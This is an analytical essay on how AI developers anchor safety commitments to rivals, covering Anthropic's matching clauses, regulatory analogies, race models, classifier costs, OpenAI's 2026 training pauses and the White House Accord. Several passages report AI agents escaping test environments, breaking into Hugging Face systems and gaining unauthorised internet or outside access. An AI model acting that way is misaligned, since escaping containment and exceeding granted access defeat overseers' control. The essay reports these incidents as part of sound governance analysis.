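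The other limit probably weakens the promise more, because the main burden of many safeguards is delay. Suppose OpenAI held every new model for 30 extra days of testing and could show that this caught serious problems. Anthropic could match the practice only by holding back its own models, which the clause doesn't require. Instead, it would have to make "a significant effort" to get the same benefit some other way, perhaps by hiring more testers. Anthropic sets no deadline for this effort in its policy and doesn't promise to announce when a competitor's safeguard has triggered it. When a safeguard would delay releases, then, the promise only requires Anthropic to work on the problem while it continues releasing models, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was doing that work.

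The promise also covers only the risks that Anthropic prioritises in its policy, including chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research. Williams and Freund note that the 2026 rewrite removed references to cyber operations, so a rival's better safeguard against hacking might not count.

Anthropic's two stronger promises, which do require delay, may soon matter more. They apply only to "highly capable" models, which the company defines by its threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed on 10 November 2026, in a filing for its share offering, that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. The day before, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Even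 if Anthropic is about to have a highly capable model, only the upleveling promise would apply if a single careless rival had a similar one.

### Two laws that follow the best performer

Some regulators have tied their standards to the best performers for decades. From 1970 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to set a limit for each toxic air pollutant that would protect public health with "an ample margin of safety". In 20 years it listed only eight pollutants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026). In 1990 Congress told the agency to start from what the cleanest plants were already achieving. The EPA could then set a first limit without proving what level was safe. AI regulators would also find it hard to determine what level is safe.

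Section 112 of the Clean Air Act requires a new plant to be at least as clean as the best controlled similar source. For existing plants, the limit must be at least as strict as the average of the best-performing 12%, or of the best five in an industry with fewer than 30 plants. The EPA cannot weaken these minimums because of cost, but it considers cost when deciding whether to set stricter limits. Anthropic's promise, by contrast, lapses altogether if matching costs too much.

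Averaging makes the rule for existing plants less sensitive to a single leader. In an industry of 50 plants, the best 12% is six plants. If they emit 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 10 grams of a pollutant per tonne of product, the limit for existing plants is the average, 5 grams. If the cleanest plant then cuts its emissions to zero, the limit for existing plants falls only to about 4.7 grams, but the limit for new plants falls from 2 grams to zero.

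The same method would give AI developers a standard well below the leader's. Among the nine companies the Future of Life Institute graded in July 2026, the best five averaged 1.83, compared with 2.66 for Anthropic and 0.88 for the median developer. The average includes some weak performers because five firms are more than half of such a small industry.

The law gives existing plants up to three years to comply, plus a possible fourth to install equipment. The president can also exempt a plant for two years at a time if the technology is unavailable and the exemption serves national security. Writing the rules took much longer. Congress wanted them all finished by November 2000, but the agency didn't complete the last of its 96 standards for major sources until 2004, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General (2007). AI developers replace their best models within months, so a similar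 process for AI would have to be far quicker.

Pollution did fall. The EPA projected that its standards for major sources would cut emissions by about 1.7 million tons a year once fully in force. EHS Daily Advisor's *Major Findings from the Second Integrated Urban Air Report to Congress* gives the agency's 2014 estimate that laws and regulations had removed 1.5 million tons a year from industrial and other stationary sources since 1990. Both figures are the EPA's own. *A Retrospective Study of EPA's Air Toxics Program* examined five of the most expensive early rules and found that important reductions in printing and in pulp and paper began before the compliance dates. The reduction in pulp and paper was smaller than the EPA had expected.

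Japan's Top Runner programme, which began in 1999, applies a similar idea to energy efficiency. The government sets a target for a product category, such as refrigerators, based on the most efficient product on sale and likely technical progress. Manufacturers usually have three to ten years to reach it. Each manufacturer must meet the target on average across the units it sells, so it can keep some inefficient models. Small producers and some specialised products are exempt. If a company misses its target, the government can name it publicly, order it to improve and eventually fine it.

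Japan's economy ministry reported that refrigerators became 55% more efficient between 1998 and 2004, compared with the roughly 31% it had expected. Air conditioners improved by 68% between 1997 and 2004, close to the expected 66%. Some of this improvement would have happened without the programme, and the overshoot for refrigerators suggests their target was not very demanding.

In both systems the law binds the laggards as well as the leader, and long lead times let companies spread the cost. A voluntary promise binds only the firms that make it, which are likely to be the more careful ones. But laws can also be reversed. The Congressional Research Service records that the EPA repealed its Mercury and Air Toxics Standards in 2026.

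### Would the leader hold back?

If every improvement becomes a duty, a company may prefer not to improve. Weitzman, who later proposed the climate assembly, analysed a version of this problem in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980). In his model, a factory earns a bonus of b for each unit it produces above a target, and planners respond by raising the next target by a fraction λ of the excess. An extra unit therefore earns a bonus this year but reduces the bonuses in later years. If the factory discounts the future at a rate of r a year, the extra unit is worth only

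b × r / (r + λ).

With a bonus of 100, a discount rate of 10% and half of any excess added to the next target, an extra unit is worth about 17 to the factory, so it has little reason to reveal how much it can produce.

When the leading AI developer adds a safeguard, it immediately adds to its rivals' duties. Whether this hurts the leader depends on what the safeguard does for it. If a bank chooses a developer for its better security, the developer loses that advantage once its rivals match it, so it may hide the safeguard or not build it at all. But if the safeguard mainly costs money, the leader gains when its rivals have to pay for it too. In the five-firm model, developer A starts 40 points above its average rival, and this disadvantage disappears when the others follow. Amodei asks new recruits to tell rival companies why they chose Anthropic, as one would expect from a firm that wants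 to be followed.

Weitzman's ratchet does affect the leader later, if it has also promised to match its best rival. Anthropic is about to try waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using the model for research on improving future models. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes the wait as experimental. If rivals copied it under a strict matching promise, Anthropic could not drop it without breaking its own promise, even if the wait proved useless. Companies would then have a reason to avoid experiments. A pledge could solve this by excluding safeguards that a firm has announced as trials.

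Concealment is harder to prevent, because secrecy is sometimes justified. Anthropic's risk reports may omit trade secrets and details that someone could exploit to cause harm. A full description of a misuse filter could help other developers copy it but also help attackers get around it. Zinner quotes the company as saying that some redactions in its August 2026 report removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Those redactions concerned progress in AI research, but the report also covers safeguards, and a company could easily give similar reasons for hiding a safeguard it wanted to keep to itself.

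The Clean Air Act has three provisions that soften the ratchet:

- **Recent advances:** When the EPA calculates the average of the best 12%, it leaves out plants that only recently reached the strictest recognised emission rate. The cut-off is 18 months before the agency proposes a standard or 30 months before it issues one, whichever is later.
- **Early cuts:** A plant that cut its emissions by at least 90% before the EPA proposed a standard can have six extra years to meet it. For particulates, the cut must be at least 95%.
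- **Early equipment:** A plant that installed the best available controls before the EPA issued a standard does not have to meet it until five years after the installation.

AI developers could borrow the first idea by agreeing that a new safeguard counts towards the anchor only after, say, six months in use. The leader would keep its advantage for that long, but the public would wait longer for other firms to catch up.

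### Judging each firm by the others

Economists have another partial answer to the ratchet. Shleifer, in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985), considers a regulator that sets prices for similar local monopolies, such as water companies. If the regulator bases each company's price on its own costs, a company that becomes more efficient is rewarded with a lower price. Shleifer's solution is to base it on the average cost of the other companies. For company i in a group of n, the price is

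pᵢ = (sum of the other companies' costs) / (n − 1).

Company i's own costs don't appear in the formula, so it keeps everything it saves by becoming more efficient. The regulator also pays each company the average amount that the others spend on reducing their costs.

Under a safety pledge based on this idea, each developer would match the average of its rivals. In the five-firm model, where the developers start at 90, 70, 60, 50 and 20, A's rivals average 50, and A can't raise its own requirement until the others respond to what it does. D must rise to 60 and E to 67.5 in the first round. This raises the averages, so firms have to raise their levels again, and after seven rounds B, C, D and E are all within 5 points of A. The industry approaches the leader's level, as it does when everyone promises to match the most careful rival, but A keeps part of its lead for several rounds. Seven rounds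 would take seven years with annual reviews, which is much too slow for AI, and less than two years with quarterly reviews.

Slower matching helps a leader that wins customers through better safeguards, but it hurts one that is waiting for its rivals to share a burden. A voluntary pledge also has no regulator to reward good performance with money, as Shleifer's scheme does. His scheme depends on the companies being similar and not colluding. Five developers who all promised to match the average could agree to leave their safeguards unchanged.

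### Have safeguards spread between developers?

Safety frameworks spread quickly. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI followed three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic has said it hoped others would draw on its example, and many did. But imitation explains only part of the spread, because governments were also pushing for frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish them.

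It is less clear which company led on filters against biological misuse. In October 2024 Anthropic published a plan for classifiers, which are models that check users' requests and the AI's answers in real time. OpenAI put a monitor for biological and chemical risks on its o3 and o4-mini models in April 2025, a month before Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections. In August xAI described similar filters for Grok 4. OpenAI may have learned from Anthropic's plan, but a simpler explanation also fits the timing. Several companies' models may have been becoming dangerous in the same way at about the same time.

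Risk reports have been slower to spread. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, introduced broader risk reports later that month, and issued another *Risk Report* (2026) in August. In March, Williams and Freund wrote that no other frontier developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. They also point out that California and the European Union expect companies to give regulators broadly similar information. If other developers start to write such reports, they may do so more because of the law than because of Anthropic's example.

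Two practices from late 2026 are too recent to judge. Anthropic committed on its own to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September, advocated similar steps for the whole industry. OpenAI and Anthropic have also both delayed training. According to Lotz, OpenAI did so in September after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet. Anthropic did so in November, and Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted the delay.

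On this evidence, a careful leader influences other developers, most clearly in what they publish. It is much harder to find a case where one company adopted an expensive safeguard only because a rival had it. None of these examples tests Anthropic's upleveling promise, because Anthropic was usually the company that others might have copied.

### Is the European "state of the art" the same anchor?

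The European Union's AI Act comes closest to legally requiring AI developers to follow the leader. It requires companies with the most capable models to evaluate them using methods that reflect the state of the art. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can comply. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to have a state-of-the-art safety framework and to run model evaluations that are at least state of the art.

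The code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond what developers already accept as best practice. This could be more demanding than matching the most careful rival. If university researchers found a better way to test models, the method might count before any company had used it. This definition also addresses the problem in the tugboat case, where a whole industry had failed to adopt a useful device.

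The wording is less strict for the safeguards themselves, which only have to be "appropriate". Under the code, this will often mean at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced measure can conclusively rule out the risk. So a developer that invents a better test raises the standard for its rivals more directly than one that builds a better filter.

The code also doesn't specify a rival for companies to match or a score to reach. The European Commission has to judge what the state of the art is. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine developers that break the Act up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must show by other means that they meet the Act's requirements.

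## Should a firm hold an absolute floor regardless of rivals?

Unlike the European Union, which can hold a whole industry to a standard, a developer acting alone can bind only itself. The simplest way to do so is to set an absolute floor.

### The case for a floor

In the five-firm model, developer A's floor stayed at 60 whether the least careful rival was at 20, 10 or 0. A also needed no information about its rivals, so misjudging them could not lead it to weaken its safeguards.

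Outsiders can check a floor more easily than a conditional pledge. If Anthropic had used its 2024 footnote, a critic checking whether it was entitled to would have needed to know what a rival's unreleased model could do, how the rival protected it, and whether that protection was equivalent to Anthropic's. If a company instead promises a misuse filter on every model that could help with biological weapons, a critic can try to get past the filter. The advantage is smaller for security and internal monitoring, which outsiders can rarely test, and it disappears if the company promises only "adequate" safeguards.

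A developer that halts work to keep its promise also gives outsiders evidence about the danger. Suppose a halt costs $50 million. A developer that expects to lose $80 million from an accident will halt, and one that expects to lose $20 million will not, so outsiders can tell which expects the larger loss. If a halt cost only $10 million, both would halt and outsiders could not tell them apart.

Williams and Freund think a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible signal of this kind, and might have prompted governments and other companies to act. They expect a much weaker reaction if Anthropic calls the risk unacceptably high in a report and goes ahead anyway. The signal is harder to interpret when a company has other reasons to pause, such as a security failure it has to fix regardless.

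### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this to mean that the company would pause if safeguards fell behind. The 2026 rewrite removed that language. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said its biggest change was the move away from implied promises to pause.

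Anthropic mainly argues that if a careful company stops, it loses influence to less careful rivals. An example with invented numbers shows what this argument depends on. Suppose one company will be the first to build an AI that can replace its own researchers, and the chance of a catastrophe is 5% if that company is Anthropic and 10% if it is a rival.

| What Anthropic does | Chance that it is first | Risk if it is first | Risk if a rival is first | Overall risk |
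|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on | 50% | 5% | 10% | 7.5% |
| Stops indefinitely | 10% | 5% | 10% | 9.5% |
| Stops indefinitely, and governments respond with stricter rules | 10% | 5% | 7% | 6.8% |
| Delays briefly and halves its own risk | 40% | 2.5% | 10% | 7.0% |

On these numbers, an indefinite stop that changes nobody else's behaviour makes the world more dangerous. A stop that leads to stricter rules makes it safer, as does a short delay that the company uses well. The argument from influence is therefore much stronger against an indefinite stop than against a delay of a few weeks.

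The argument that stopping would raise the overall risk also depends on Anthropic being safer than its rivals, and every developer has an interest in believing that about itself. If the risk were 10% whichever developer came first, Anthropic could stop without raising it.

Anthropic's other main argument is that a company may be tempted to deny having reached a threshold if reaching it would be burdensome. This applies to a promise with a trigger, such as "we will pause if a model can do X and we lack safeguard Y", because the company that would have to pause also decides whether the model can do X. A promise that covers every model has no such trigger. A company could also keep the trigger and let an outside evaluator decide when a model has reached it.

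Karnofsky adds that companies know too little to choose binding commitments wisely, and will regret some of them. He has stressed how much work it took to develop and implement the ASL-3 protections, and he thinks the highest security level on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND isn't currently possible. A company that promised to reach that level before building a certain model would in effect be promising not to build it. He had also hoped that voluntary commitments would lead to regulation, but he no longer expects enough of it.

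### How critics replied

Williams and Freund were "rather negative" about the rewrite at first, but came to prefer it to the alternatives. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the escape clause in its footnote, or dropped it openly. Pausing would have meant falling behind, and using the footnote would have rewarded Anthropic for understating the risk it added. They accept dropping the promise openly because they think the collective action problem is real.

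They still think the retreat makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy a model with unacceptable risks. While the promise stood, a company that deployed such a model would have faced public scrutiny and possibly government intervention. They worry about this less than other critics do because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

Williams and Freund also argue that Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises. It could have guaranteed a minimum number of staff or a minimum budget for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of ability. These promises would be much less of a burden than a pause, and a company could keep them even if all its rivals were careless. They add that if Anthropic believes no company can solve the problem alone, it should press harder for regulation.

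Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is more critical. He thanks Anthropic for admitting that it would not keep its promises, which he considers far better than breaking them quietly later. But he thinks Anthropic did break them, and that people had relied on them when deciding whether to support the company. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of Anthropic, who recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like a sailor tied to a mast. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wants to hold the company accountable for having made the promise.

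Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic may now be the first to cross a danger threshold, a change that can be missed when comparing the old and new safeguards. Under the footnote, it could lower its requirements only after a rival had crossed a threshold or was about to. He expects the change to make other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety, and future agreements between companies and governments harder to reach.

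His objection about trust seems right, but it applies to promises the company won't keep, not to modest ones it will. Anthropic got credit under the old policy for a willingness to pause that its leaders may never have had. If it had committed to a lower floor, it would have received less credit but would also have had less to retract.

Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost. In November 2026 the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. That may or may not be long and costly enough to meet his test. The delay shows that a company can stop without having promised to, but nobody could have counted on it in advance. A floor is useful largely because other people can plan around it.

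### The minimum Anthropic kept

Anthropic kept a floor of ASL-3 protections for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons. These protections were already in place, so keeping them is easier than fulfilling a promise to build something new. Under the old policy, Anthropic might have had to withdraw a model that it could not protect to this level. Williams and Freund find it unclear whether the company would now pause if it could not meet its unconditional commitments. A floor is more convincing when the company also states what it will stop doing if it fails to meet that floor.

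### What race models say about going it alone

Economists and philosophers have tried to calculate how much a firm loses by taking care when its rivals do not. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and influential model. In it, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a skill level c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins.

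A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if the winner causes a disaster. The number e measures enmity, or how much a team minds losing to a rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's skill, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses s, the runner-up can overtake it with a safety level just below s − Δ, which is then also roughly its payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). The runner-up has no reason to overtake as long as s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), so the leader can choose a safety level of up to

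s = Δ / e,

or 1 if Δ is larger than e. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6, leaving a 40% chance of disaster.

If teams instead know nobody's skill, including their own, and skill is spread evenly between 0 and μ, each of n teams chooses

s = μ / (n × e),

again up to a maximum of 1. With μ = 1 and enmity of 0.5, two teams would both be perfectly safe, but five teams would each choose 0.4, leaving a 60% chance of disaster. More teams and more enmity therefore make the race more dangerous. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities.

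In the same model, a leader with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5 would choose a safety level of 0.6 anyway, so a floor of 0.6 or lower doesn't reduce its payoff. If it instead promises perfect safety (s = 1) whatever its rivals do, and it has one rival, that rival overtakes it with a safety level just under 0.7. The chance of disaster falls from 40% to about 30%, which benefits the public, but the leader's payoff falls from 0.6 to about 0.35.

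The result reverses if there are two equally skilled rivals. Once the leader has taken itself out of contention, each rival can win by being slightly less safe than the other, so they undercut each other until neither has any safety left and disaster is certain. This is the extreme case of Anthropic's argument about influence, which depends on how fiercely the remaining companies compete once the careful one has dropped back.

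The model exaggerates the danger of a high floor because it assumes that there is only one prize, that no customer prefers the safer product, and that no government reacts when a company stops. The leader also chooses a single level of safety for the whole race, so the model cannot show the effect of a short delay. Still, it suggests that a company can hold a floor near the level it would keep anyway without losing much, and that losses can rise sharply above that level.

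*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies races between states that trade safety for performance. It highlights that the trailing side may gamble on an unsafe system because it would otherwise lose. A floor is therefore hardest for a losing company to keep, and a leader that promises one may break that promise if it falls behind.

*Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) examines promises directly. In its model, unsafe developers move faster than safe ones but risk a disaster that wipes out their gains, and developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most. Punishing everyone who takes risks can do harm when the danger is small, because it slows useful innovation. Results are better when developers may choose whether to sign a binding safety agreement and only signatories that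 break it are punished. In every short race that Han and colleagues considered, this arrangement led to good outcomes for society.

That result depends on the punishment. A company that publishes a floor on its own makes a promise like those in the model, but usually nobody can punish it for breaking the promise.

### What safeguards have cost in practice

The measured drawbacks of safeguards vary widely and can shrink quickly. Anthropic's misuse classifiers are the best-documented example. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers tested the first version against a large set of attempts to trick a model into giving dangerous help, and it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers also increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7% and made it refuse an additional 0.38% of users' ordinary requests.

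*Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, reports that an improved version needs roughly 1% extra computing power and wrongly refuses 0.05% of harmless requests. That is about 500 in a million, compared with about 3,800 for the first version. The improved version uses less computing power largely because a lightweight first check screens every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more.

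Falling costs strengthen the case for acting alone. In the example with five developers, the safeguard cost 10 units but saved a firm that adopted it alone only 4, so no firm would do so. If the cost fell by the same proportion as the classifiers' computing overhead, it would be about 0.4 units, and every firm would adopt the safeguard on its own. Firms would hardly need to promise a floor made of such safeguards. But some firm had to pay for the expensive first version, and a promise may be most useful at that stage.

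Other safeguards still use substantial resources. OpenAI's new monitoring, for example, adds an overhead of roughly 20%. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an interview in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that OpenAI's chief research officer said the company had moved 5% to 10% of its computing resources away from training. How far a delay sets a firm back is harder to estimate, because it depends on what rivals do in the meantime.

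### OpenAI's halt in the summer of 2026

OpenAI gave the clearest example of such a delay after its agents broke into computers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July 2026. It first stopped running its most advanced models in research environments where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored some of this work fairly quickly, then reviewed the rest case by case. In August it disclosed the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run and many research projects involving the Astra model stayed on hold.

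Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns. It also reported that the company's Preparedness Framework had committed it to pausing development once a model reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI's early evidence about Astra pointed to that threshold, so a rule it had already written, without reference to rivals' speed, helped cause the pause. But the break-in was another reason, and OpenAI might have stopped without the rule.

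OpenAI's closest rival, Anthropic, did not follow. Days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing, after the company accidentally gave them an internet connection. Axios observed that the two companies had reversed their usual roles, and that neither was stopping altogether.

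OpenAI acknowledged that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not give a figure. If American developers are typically about three months apart, as Amodei's description of the race suggests, a two-week delay is roughly 15% of that lead. That is a noticeable loss, but far from the ruin predicted in the argument about influence. The total loss was larger, because the biggest run and many smaller projects were delayed longer.

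A halt can also save a company money by helping it keep researchers. Several of OpenAI's senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have gone if the company had not paused.

Two weeks turned out to be too short. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI paused training again in late September, after its agents got out of a secure test environment for a second time. The improvements it had made after the July break-in had not been enough. This time the company set no end date, and a spokesperson said training would resume only once OpenAI was confident in additional safeguards. That condition protects the public better than a fixed number of weeks, but OpenAI itself decides when it has been met.

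### The White House Accord as a shared floor

If a firm would lose too much by holding a floor alone, several firms can adopt one together. As the five-firm model showed, a careful firm loses less when its rivals accept the same minimum. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, published on 29 September 2026, is an attempt at this. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.

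Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". The companies agreed to set up robust internal controls and have an independent external auditor assess whether those controls work. A committee of each company's board would then review the internal and external auditors' findings.

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December 2026, the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on the following dates, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

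| Step for each company | Due by |
|---|---|
| Safety-monitoring team set up inside the company | End of December 2026 |
| Outside auditor hired | End of December 2026 |
| Plan and schedule for technical controls made public | End of December 2026 |
| Minimum internal standards for the controls in force | End of January 2027 |
| First compliance review by independent board members (an aim only) | End of January 2027 |

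These are useful steps. The Future of Life Institute found in July that almost no developer obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations, so it would be a real change if six companies hired auditors. Outsiders can also easily check whether a company has hired an auditor.

But the companies have agreed on a procedure without settling the level of safeguards. The January deadline is for "internal" standards, which suggests that each company will write its own. One could require strong security for its model weights and another very little, and both would meet the deadline. So far the accord resembles the weaker arrangement in Schmidt and Ockenfels' experiment, where groups whose members each chose their own commitment invested much less than groups that negotiated a common minimum, even when nobody enforced the promises.

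Enforcement is weaker still. The commitments are voluntary, and Stan points out that nothing determines when the auditors must finish their work. A company could hire an auditor in December and still have no finished audit a year later. The companies promised only to "aim" for the date of the board meeting. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would appoint someone to oversee it. Under Han and colleagues' model, such a promise should do little until somebody can penalise a signatory for breaking it.

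The accord's six signatories also do not include important companies such as Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba. A signatory could therefore still argue that its own safeguards are pointless if an outsider is careless. An absolute floor is supposed to rule out that argument, but for that a company would have to say explicitly that its minimum standards apply whatever non-signatories do.

The signatories wrote that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into laws and regulations. Amodei called the accord "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Lawmakers could use the January standards as a first draft if they are specific and similar, but if each company writes down what it already does, the accord will only record the six companies' existing floors.

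### A floor that its owner can rewrite

A firm can lower its own absolute floor, even though its rivals can't. Anthropic always reserved the right to revise its policy, and used that right in February 2026 to remove the implied promise to pause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced it would rewrite its framework on the same day that it disclosed its August pause. OpenAI described the revision as part of a general tightening, but it could also loosen the rules the next time they required an expensive halt.

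A developer is most tempted to rewrite its floor when the floor matters most. Suppose breaking or rewriting a promise would cost a developer $50 million in lost trust, staff and customers. It will keep the promise while the safeguards cost $30 million, and rewrite it if a stronger rival raises the cost of keeping it to $80 million. In practice, the floor depends on rivals because competition determines how much it costs to keep. A developer that wants a more binding promise has to make rewriting it more expensive or give up control over that decision.

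California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, already requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If they make a significant change, they must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. A developer would therefore risk a fine if it quietly ignored its floor, but not if it openly lowered it.

A developer could go further by promising that any weakening will take effect only after a delay longer than it takes to build a new model, say 12 months, and will never apply to models already in training. The developer could still correct a mistaken commitment, which was Karnofsky's concern, but it could not rewrite the rules to release a model they had just blocked. This works only if the developer cannot change the delay itself at short notice. It could also give an outside body a veto over any weakening,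 or sign a contract that costs it money if it goes below the floor.

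## How can a firm tell what its rivals are doing?

A firm with an absolute floor can keep its promise without knowing anything about its rivals. With any other anchor, it has to choose which rivals count, find a way to compare their safeguards, gather evidence and decide who judges it.

GovAI breaks the judgement behind a downward clause into three parts. The firm must establish that a rival's model has passed a danger threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. A firm with an independent 80% chance of getting each part right would get all three right about half the time.

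Telling which protections a model requires is hard even for the company that developed it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model required them.

### Who counts as a rival?

The choice of reference group matters most when the anchor is the least careful rival. If a sixth developer with no safeguards joins the five-firm model, the minimum falls from 20 to 0 and the median from 60 to 55, while the maximum stays at 90.

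Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest case. A developer can train such a model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can retrain it to comply and run it without any outside filter. The developer can't monitor those users, withdraw the model or protect the weights from theft, since they are already public. If a downward clause counts an open-weight model that has passed the relevant threshold, the clause remains available permanently, even if the developer's next model is safer.

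The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades suggest a wide gap between companies that keep the weights of their best models private and those known largely for open-weight models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in the first group, averaged 2.32, while Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, in the second, averaged 0.64. The grades cover each company's overall conduct, so they are only indirect evidence of how well a particular model resists misuse.

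Firms well behind the frontier can also trigger a downward clause. OpenAI's clause refers to fixed levels of capability, so a rival could trigger it with a model that OpenAI overtook long ago. Suppose OpenAI crosses the High threshold in January and an open-weight developer crosses it in October. OpenAI could then cite that developer when setting safeguards for new High models, even if OpenAI's models were far more capable. OpenAI would still have to judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise. A clause that counted only rivals with equally capable models would avoid the problem.

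An open-weight developer can also keep an upward clause from taking effect. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors applies only if every developer with highly capable models can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained. A company that had published the weights of such a model could hardly make that argument, so a single release might permanently prevent the promise from applying.

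Other developers' frameworks used even broader reference groups when GovAI reviewed them in October 2025. Microsoft compared its models with available tools and information, explicitly including open-weight models. Meta treated a model as critical only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, that test would exempt every later Meta model once another company's model could enable the same catastrophe, though GovAI finds it unclear how Meta applies the test.

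Firms have good reasons not to let one unguarded model set the standard for misuse filters. GovAI points out that attackers may not know which model is the most dangerous, and may find an open-weight model harder to set up than a familiar commercial one. They may also achieve more by combining two models than by using either alone. A filter on a popular commercial model can therefore prevent harm even when an unguarded model of similar ability is available.

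### Comparing unlike safeguards

Once a firm has chosen its reference group, it has to decide how to compare companies that are careful in different ways. Suppose rival B scores 80 out of 100 for misuse filters and 40 for security, while rival C scores 50 and 80. If both safeguards count equally, B averages 60 and C averages 65, so B counts as less careful. If filters make up 70% of the score, B gets 68 and C gets 59, so C counts as less careful. A firm that can set the weights after seeing the scores can often pick weights that produce the anchor it wants.

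Comparing one safeguard at a time avoids the need for weights, but it can leave a firm less careful overall than any of its rivals. A firm that matched the least careful rival on each safeguard could fall to C's 50 for filters and B's 40 for security, giving it an average of 45, lower than either rival's average. OpenAI's clause has a version of this problem because it treats biological, cyber and self-improvement risks separately. If one rival were careless about biology and another about hacking, OpenAI might be able to drop to just above the weaker rival in each area.

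Comparing results also makes more sense than comparing methods because, as GovAI notes, different techniques can achieve equivalent protection. To compare filters, a firm could give the same outside testers the same number of hours with each company's model and count how many attacks succeed. Security is harder to compare this way, since a firm can't try to break into its rivals' computers.

### How much proof should a clause require?

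OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" a rival's lapse before it can weaken its safeguards. Anthropic needs "strong evidence" that its competitors are careful before it has to strengthen its own. Only OpenAI's standard favours safety when the evidence is unclear, because Anthropic would then not have to strengthen its safeguards.

Suppose a firm judges a rival on 100 occasions, and the rival is careful on 50 and careless on the other 50. The firm can mistake a careful rival for a careless one (a false alarm) or a careless rival for a careful one (a missed lapse).

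A downward clause requires proof that the rival is careless, and an upward clause that it is careful. Suppose a loose standard of proof is met in 45 of the 50 cases where the required claim is true and 15 of the 50 where it is false, while a demanding standard is met in only 20 of the true cases and 1 of the false ones.

| Clause | Standard of proof | False alarms | Missed lapses | Occasions when the firm must have strong safeguards |
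|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downward | Loose | 15 | 5 | 40 |
| Downward | Demanding | 1 | 30 | 79 |
| Upward | Loose | 5 | 15 | 60 |
| Upward | Demanding | 30 | 1 | 21 |

The demanding standard nearly doubles how often a firm with a downward clause must keep strong safeguards, but cuts it by about two-thirds for a firm with an upward clause.

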